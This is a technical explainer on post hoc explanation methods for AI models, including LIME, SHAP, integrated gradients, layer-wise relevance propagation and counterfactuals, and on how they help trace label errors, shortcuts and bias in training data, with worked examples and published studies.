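# Post hoc explanations of AI models and what they reveal about errors and bias in training data

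## What a post hoc explanation is and how data faults reach a model

A post hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's conclusion, produced after the model reaches it. Such explanations are used for models whose workings people cannot read directly, which includes most current models. A developer collects training data, typically inputs paired with recorded answers (labels), and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the labels. The resulting model may sort photographs or score loan applications well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why a particular application failed. To get an explanation, someone applies a separate method to the model and its output or, if the model produces language, asks the model to explain its output.

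People can use post hoc explanations to look for faults in training data. A model learns whatever regularities its training examples contain, including accidental and unjust ones, so knowing what it learned may help trace the examples responsible. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists evaluating training data among the reasons a system's builder might want an explanation.

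### Readable models, logged traces and explanations after the fact

Some models are their own explanation. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules for a dataset and certifies that no other list of the same class does better on the training data. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of whether a person will reoffend within two years:

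1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

That list is the entire model. For a 22-year-old man with two priors, the second line applies and is the reason for the prediction. The first line uses sex, and anyone who objects to that can see it. On these data, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.

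Whether a model is readable by design depends partly on its size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing models that assigns weights to the words of an input. Some researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

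A logged trace is different again. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, advised physicians on bloodstream infections by applying several hundred hand-written rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" that the program built during each consultation. Each node recorded a goal, such as identifying an organism, the questions and rules the program had tried in order to reach it, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. In one sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. The physician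 can then type HOW to ask where the gram stain came from, and the program replies that the physician entered it in answer to question 11.

MYCIN's account consists of the steps that actually ran, so nobody has to guess at them. But Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, call MYCIN's answers accurate about only a portion of its reasoning and note that the rules often omit the medical grounds behind them. For instance, the rule that pairs carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside antibiotic omits the reason for combining them, which is that they work better together.

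A complete log of a neural network's computation would list every multiplication, but no line of it would be a rule that a physician could read. The post hoc approach therefore doesn't try to show the mechanism. *Explaining Explanations in AI* distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions, from post hoc explanation, which concerns how it behaved and why. Many post hoc methods need only the ability to send the model inputs and collect outputs, and developers can use them without sacrificing accuracy.

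The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. Rudin (2018) prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary.

### Four principles, and the gap between the first and the third

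"Principle" can suggest an ethical rule or a legal duty. In the NIST report it means a fundamental property of a system that someone intends to be explainable. NIST is a measurement institute, and the report offers the principles as a starting point for measuring explanations. There are four:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand what the system supplies.
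- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only with sufficient confidence in its output.

Phillips and colleagues state that a system can satisfy the principle called "explanation" even if its explanation is incorrect or unintelligible. The "meaningful" principle requires that the audience understand the explanation, but not that it be true. A loan system that prints "income too low" under every refusal gives an explanation that applicants understand. If the model actually based its decisions on postcode, the system fully meets these two principles but completely fails the principle of explanation accuracy.

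Explanation accuracy is also distinct from decision accuracy, which is whether the model's conclusion is right. A model can reach the right conclusion and still come with a wrong explanation. For finding data faults, the most useful combination may be a wrong conclusion with an accurate explanation, because the explanation then correctly describes how the model reached the error. Researchers have long had standard measures of decision accuracy, but in 2021, according to the NIST report, they were still developing measures for explanations.

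Knowledge limits are more closely tied to the data than the name suggests. In the report's example, a bird species classifier receives a picture of an apple and should indicate that it found no bird. A system without that safeguard returns a species anyway, and a post hoc method will still produce an explanation for that result.

### Kinds of explanation, and two distinctions

Research on data faults often uses five kinds of post hoc explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. For images, software usually displays these scores as a heat map. Concept explanations measure how much the output depends on a property people can name, such as a colour. The method represents that property as a direction in the model's internal activations, called a concept vector. Explanations by training example identify the training examples that most influenced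 the output, or that the model represents as most similar to the input. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a slightly higher income that would have got an applicant the loan. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer.

Any of these explanations may be local, meaning it concerns one conclusion, or global, meaning it concerns the model overall. A heat map for one photograph is local, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. A global explanation might be a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one everywhere, or a summary of many local explanations. Someone looking for data faults usually needs both kinds, because one odd heat map could be an accident, and a summary of thousands of conclusions can hide the odd case that would have prompted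 the right question.

The more important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's conclusion depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to imitate them, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes that output match what the model being explained computed. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

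An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

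*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in language models' self-explanations on two datasets, with another language model, GPT-4o, scoring plausibility. The paper cautions that the sample is small. Because the correlation is across models, it also offers little help in judging whether one convincing explanation from a single model is faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few examples of post hoc methods that are consistently faithful, and cites work in which the faithfulness of feature attribution varies with both the task and the model. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and region of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

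### Faults in the data

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort a model's faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model itself (for example, a coding bug that resets some of its trained numbers), or the input at the time of use. The training data faults they test are label errors and shortcuts. A fuller list of data faults needs two more classes.

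A label error is a training example whose recorded answer is wrong, such as a photograph of a dog filed under "bird".

A shortcut is a model's reliance on a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The best-known cue is a copyright watermark on pictures of horses. A dataset can contain such cues even when every label is correct, because examples with the same label can have other features in common.

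Missing or under-represented cases are a fault in a dataset's composition. If a dataset contains few patients of some kind, errors on them add little to the total error that training is designed to reduce, so the model can keep performing poorly on them even when its average performance looks fine. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time won't find this fault, because no single example is defective.

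The remaining class covers labels that accurately record the wrong thing, so checking them against the records will find no mistakes. Some record a past injustice. Lipton mentions crime-forecasting models that help police forces decide where to send officers. These models can absorb racial bias from past records and help perpetuate it by sending more police to neighbourhoods that already had too many. Other labels measure a stand-in for what the model is meant to predict. Models of reoffending typically learn from arrests, but a person can offend without being arrested or be arrested without having offended.

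### From the hospital ward to the wrong conclusion

The classes overlap in practice. Lipton gives an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted pneumonia patients' probability of death assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma.

The fault began with the data collection. Doctors treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, and because of that treatment fewer of them died, so the records accurately linked asthma with survival. Training adopts patterns that reduce error on the examples, so the model learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It used asthma as a shortcut, a cue standing in for the extra care. One could equally say that the label measured the wrong thing, since it recorded whether patients died under the treatment they received, while a triage nurse needs to know how badly they need treatment. If a hospital had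 used the model for triage, it would have given these patients less aggressive care and removed the treatment that had kept them alive.

A good test score is not evidence that the training data lack this fault if the test set shares it. Developers normally make a test set by holding back a random portion of the data they collected for training. The asthmatic patients in that portion had received the same aggressive treatment and survived at the same high rate, so the model's low risk estimates for them count as correct. A model that instead estimated the high risk these patients would face without special care would score lower on the test.

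Testing a model on data that separates the cue from the label exposes a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues had such data because they planted the fault themselves. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, and then showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It matched the empty backgrounds to their paired animals with 97 percent accuracy. With real data, nobody knows in advance which cue to separate from the label, and explanations are supposed to identify it.

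### The inference from explanation to data

Using an explanation in this way takes two inferences, either of which can be wrong. The investigator infers from the explanation what the model relies on, and then infers from that what is wrong in the data.

Rudin gives an example of how relying on an explanation can mislead. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both are correlated with race in the available datasets, a rule about race could reproduce such a model's predictions fairly well. An investigator who believed that rule explained the model would delete race from the data, although the model had never used it. Rudin thinks this may be what happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. She claims only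 that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. This does not clear COMPAS, which outsiders cannot inspect because it is proprietary.

Heat maps can fail in less obvious ways. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly show where in the image the evidence lies, but they don't show what the model does with that part of the image, so an investigator still has to guess which property of the fur or the background the training data tied to the label.

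Even when an explanation correctly identifies what a model relies on, tracing that reliance to a fault in the training data takes knowledge that the explanation does not contain. A strange conclusion may come from a coding bug or a badly prepared input, with nothing wrong in the training data. Whether a cue is improper also depends on the task. Asthma is a good sign of lower risk for forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die under a hospital's present practice. Relying on it for triage is a fault, and it took someone who knew how the ward treated asthmatic patients to see why.

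An explanation can also look normal when the data are faulty. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of their training images and compared heat maps for the same image from two models, one trained with that image correctly labelled and one with it mislabelled. On a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 across all the attribution methods tested. The same family of methods had marked the sky and the bamboo in the experiment with planted backgrounds, but a wrong label occupies no part of the picture. A heat map that correctly picks out the dog looks much the same whether the image was labelled a dog or a bird.

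## Finding which parts of an input drove a conclusion

Feature attribution methods define an input's contribution to the output in different ways. Some hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Others calculate how the output would respond to a very small change in the input. Still others work backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs.

An invented example helps to compare them. A classifier reads chest radiographs and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Two cues in the image affect the output. One is an opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung that is a medical sign of pneumonia. The other is a metal tag that one hospital puts in the corner of its films, which is not a medical sign. The output is 0.1 with neither cue, 0.7 with the tag alone, 0.3 with the opacity alone and 0.8 with both. The radiograph in question has both, so the rise to explain is 0.7,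 from 0.1 to 0.8.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
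2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. LIME deletes the missing words and greys out the missing superpixels.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a sum with one coefficient for each part present. The coefficients are the explanation.

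Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for the simple model, $x$ for the original input, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy still has. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. In practice, $\Omega$ caps the number of parts with nonzero coefficients.

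The radiograph has only two parts of interest, so there are four possible copies. Suppose the intact image has weight 1, the copies with one cue missing have weight 0.5, and the copy with both missing has weight 0.1. The best fit then gives the tag 0.52 and the opacity 0.12. These add up to 0.64 rather than 0.7 because the tag adds 0.6 when the opacity is hidden but only 0.5 when it is visible, so no simple sum can match all four outputs. With the same classifier but a $\sigma$ so large that all four copies counted equally, the tag would get 0.55 and the opacity 0.15.

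Ribeiro and colleagues name two cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. If the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input, a simple sum won't describe it. The random copies also introduce sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook. Running LIME twice on the same input is an easy precaution.

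### Shapley values and SHAP

The tag's contribution depends on whether the opacity is already visible, and LIME gives it a compromise value that varies with the weights. Shapley values instead follow a fixed rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the increase in the group's earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders.

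The tag and the opacity can be added to the radiograph in two orders. If the tag comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.7, a credit of 0.6, and the opacity then adds 0.1. If the opacity comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, a credit of 0.2, and the tag then adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the tag (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and the opacity (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. These credits sum to 0.7, the output's full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

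With more features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to AI models under the name SHAP. They showed that several existing methods, LIME among them, all produce explanations of one form, a starting value plus a score for each feature present. Within that form, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

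- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

LIME can violate the first property, as it did on the radiograph, and the third. Lundberg and Lee found that a different weighting repairs it. Their Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps $s$ of $M$ parts the weight

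$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This is infinite for the intact input and for the copy with everything missing, so the fit must pass exactly through both. For the radiograph, the sum must therefore start at 0.1 and end at 0.8, and the scores are 0.55 and 0.15.

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Software therefore samples subsets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

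### What it means to hide a feature

Most models need a number for every feature, so to calculate $v(S)$, someone has to decide what to put in place of the missing ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how much depends on this choice.

The simplest choice is one fixed set of replacement values, called a baseline. In one example, a linear model makes a prediction for a man from his height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the dataset codes men as 0, his gender gets a score of 0. If it codes men as 1, the equivalent model gives his gender a score of −10, only because zero now stands for a woman. Using the average of each column as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares the man with someone half male and half female.

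Most software instead averages over many replacement values drawn from data. The marginal version draws them regardless of the features that remain visible, while the conditional version draws only values that fit with those features. Suppose a loan model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else, and never uses postcode. Half the applicants have a high income, and they all live in one postcode area, where no other applicants live. For a high-income applicant, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal version assigns all 0.5 to income. The conditional version assigns 0.25 each to income and postcode, because either one can be inferred from the other.

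Reading the 0.25 as proof that the model used postcode would be much the same mistake that Rudin warned of with race and COMPAS. The marginal version is usually more relevant for finding shortcuts, because it measures whether the model itself responds to a column. But it includes applicants who could not exist, such as one with a low income in the rich postcode area, and a model's output for them may mean little. The conditional version avoids such cases but requires knowing how the features depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so it has to be estimated.

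The label "SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the marginal version, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but suggested treating features as independent to make the calculation practical. The term "interventional" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it for the marginal version, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacement values that follow the causal structure of the data. Chen and colleagues avoid the word, pointing out that the marginal version intervenes on the numbers going into the model, not on the things in the world that those numbers describe.

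### Gradients and integrated gradients

An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, far too many to hide in every combination. But if the model is a neural network and its internals are accessible, a single backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make heat maps. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c$, they compute

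$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

and colour each pixel by the size of its $w$, taking the largest of the three values for a colour image. A bright pixel is one where a small change would affect the score a lot. Because the map ignores the sign of $w$, it doesn't show whether making the pixel brighter would help or hurt.

To apply this to the radiograph, suppose the visibility of the tag, $t$, and of the opacity, $o$, can each vary continuously from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible). Suppose also that the output is $0.1+0.6t+0.2o-0.1to$, which reproduces the four outputs given earlier. When both cues are fully visible, the gradient is 0.5 for the tag and 0.1 for the opacity.

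A gradient describes only how the model responds to small changes around the input, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that gradients are hard to interpret for confident predictions, where they are close to zero. An investigator using gradients could therefore miss a cue because the model relies on it so heavily.

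Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by starting from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and changing it gradually into the input $x$. The method adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and adding steps if they don't match. For the radiograph, with neither cue visible in the baseline, the tag gets a score of 0.55 and the opacity gets 0.15.

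Those are also the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. They differ, for example, on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, when the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, since it alone limits the result. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input can raise the output from zero without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

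They also argued that integrated gradients follow uniquely from a set of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work has produced counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. It offers four other sets of requirements that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods, but none of these results determines which baseline a user should choose.

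The choice of baseline can hide faults in the data. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. If the baseline is black and a hospital covers patients' names with a black bar, the bar will not show up in the heat map, however much the model relies on it. With a baseline of random noise, the bar could receive a score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider noise as good as black for representing an image with no object, though they find that black may give cleaner outlines.

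### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer before by trained weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, runs this in reverse. It starts with the output score as the total "relevance" and shares it out among the units of the previous layer, then shares out each unit's portion in turn until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

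$$R_i=\sum_k R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of a unit in the later layer, $a_i$ is the output of a unit in the earlier layer, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between them. If a unit has relevance 0.8 and its two inputs supplied 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. If they supplied 3 and −1, they receive 1.2 and −0.4. Relevance can therefore be negative, and LRP heat maps often use two colours. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, red marks pixels that favour a class and blue marks those that count against it.

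The rule produces very large scores when the inputs' contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 1.01 and −1.00, the denominator is 0.01, and relevance of 0.8 turns into scores of 80.8 and −80. A common remedy is to add a small constant that moves the denominator away from zero. The histopathology study used a constant of 1 in its final layer, which in this example would give 0.8 and about −0.79. These scores are a reasonable size, but they add up to only 0.008, so almost all of the original relevance is lost.

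Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints, the main one being that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. They note that different rules can meet these constraints and give different results, so an LRP heat map means little without a record of the rules used to produce it. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that two networks can receive different LRP scores even if they give the same output for every possible input. They consider this a defect because the scores should not depend on how a network is built. This dependence matters less to someone who wants to know how relevance flows through one particular network.

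### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may have little use for a list of scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving a counterfactual explanation, based on the smallest change to the input that produces a different result. Suppose the radiograph classifier reports pneumonia whenever its output exceeds 0.5. Hiding the opacity leaves the output at 0.7, so the classifier still reports pneumonia, but hiding the tag lowers the output to 0.3. The counterfactual explanation is that the classifier would not have reported pneumonia without the tag.

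For an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input $x'$ through

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term moves the output toward the desired value $y'$, and the second keeps the altered input close to the original. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

"Smallest" depends on the distance $d$, as Wachter and colleagues show with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are race, previous grade-point average and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6. Grade-point averages vary over a much narrower range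 than LSAT scores, so the search treated an absurd change in the average as a small one. They then divided each change by how much that column typically varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the column's values from their median. Now the same student needed an LSAT score of 34.9 and no change in grades. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most columns unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

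For both black students in the example, the counterfactual included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things a decision depends on. None of the three white students' counterfactuals mentioned race, although they came from the same model.

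The smallest change to an image that flips a model's conclusion is often a faint disturbance across many pixels, which people can hardly see. Such a change gives people nothing to look for in the training data. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals for images would need a way to limit the search to realistic pictures.

### Choosing what to explain, and with which method

An attribution explains one output, so a classifier with many classes can have a different attribution for each class. In a photograph of an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME separately for each class, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which made the error look reasonable. A user who examined only the explanation for "acoustic guitar" would not have learned why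 the network gave "electric guitar" a higher probability.

An explanation also depends on whether the method explains a class's raw score or its probability. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides $e^{S_c}$ by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. If the hospital tag leaves the raw score for pneumonia at 1 but lowers the score for "healthy" from 2 to 0, the probability of pneumonia rises from 0.27 to 0.73. An explanation of the raw score would attribute nothing to the tag, while an explanation of the probability would attribute 0.46 to it. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to generate a typical picture of each class, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Someone looking for shortcuts may want to see that effect, so it helps to explain both the raw score and the probability.

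Whatever replaces a hidden part of an input can itself affect the output. If the tag sits in a dark corner of the film, a grey patch over it is a new pale object, and the classifier may respond to that. Sundararajan and colleagues note more generally that an output may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on. Trying two or three replacements shows which scores stay similar. Faithfulness tests address how to judge scores that differ between methods or settings.

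SHAP and counterfactuals suit tables because each column already has a meaning and there are usually few enough columns to handle. For images, the gradient methods and LRP need much less computation than hiding pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so evaluating just one ordering of the features in a Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the network. Grouping pixels into superpixels makes LIME and Kernel SHAP feasible, though in 2016 LIME still took about ten minutes per image on the Inception network, compared with under three seconds for a model built from a thousand decision trees. Gradients and LRP require access to the network's internals, so people using a model that a company offers only as an online service can use only the methods that alter inputs.

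For text, LIME deletes words, while integrated gradients work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, with all zeros as the baseline. For a translation model, integrated gradients must be computed separately for each piece of the output. In one English-to-German example, the method attributed the German "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

### The husky and wolf study

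The claim that feature attributions can reveal faults in training data owes much to an experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 images chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

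The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten images with the classifier's answers. It labeled eight correctly but mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. The explanation for the husky on snow highlighted the background. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

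| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before the explanations, even those who mentioned snow had suggested other patterns as well. Afterwards they were much more certain.

The change is large for such a small group, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since the two mistakes already pointed to it. The students also saw no explanations for a good classifier, so the result doesn't show how often LIME would lead people to distrust one. Snow is also an unusually easy cue to recognize because it is visible, confined to one area and familiar to everyone.

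None of the three questions was about the training data. The students worked out what the classifier relied on, and Ribeiro and colleagues already knew how the snow had got into the data.

### From a score to the training data

All of these methods use the trained model and the input. Some versions of SHAP also take replacement values from a dataset, and a counterfactual search can use a dataset to measure how much each column typically varies. None of the methods uses the training labels or any record of how the developers collected the examples.

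The tag's score of 0.55 could therefore have several causes. The hospital that uses the tag may treat sicker patients, so its films really do show pneumonia more often. Its radiologists may have recorded pneumonia too readily, in which case many labels are wrong. Or the developers may have taken most of their pneumonia cases from that hospital and most of their healthy cases from elsewhere. Each cause would need a different correction, but the score would be 0.55 in every case. The score also depends on how it is defined. The plain gradient gave the tag 0.5 and LIME gave it 0.52, and all three scores are correct because each measures something slightly different about the output.

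Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactuals, which describe what a decision depends on but not necessarily how the world works. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The statement "If he were not a Capricorn, I would not trust him" may describe the belief accurately, but it gives no information about Capricorns or where the belief came from.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was the network's design rather than its data, because the network failed to combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. In another of their experiments, a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need treated the name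 "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. This suggests an accident of the training set, but confirming it would require checking how often the name occurs there and in which questions.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94 percent of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training set, "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

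## Searching a whole dataset for repeated shortcuts

A person can read every heat map in an experiment with 60 pictures of wolves and huskies, but many image classifiers learn from more than a million pictures sorted into hundreds of classes. A shortcut confined to one class may never appear in the maps someone opens. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that compiling thousands of maps by hand is tiring, and that success depends on how observant the examiner is and how well they know the subject.

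A shortcut that a model uses routinely leaves a pattern, because the same kind of detail gets high scores in many inputs. Software can search for that. (The "Clever Hans" of the title was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of its questioners. Researchers use the name for models that rely on shortcuts.)

### Clustering the heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It sorts the heat maps for a class into groups, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of every map:

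1. Compute a heat map for each image in the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps it most resembles.
4. Divide the graph into clusters that have strong links inside them and weak links between them.
5. Inspect the images and maps in any cluster that stands well apart from the rest.

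The fourth step uses a standard technique called spectral clustering. Let $A_{ij}$ be the similarity between maps $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are each map's total similarity to the others. The software computes the eigenvalues of

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$$

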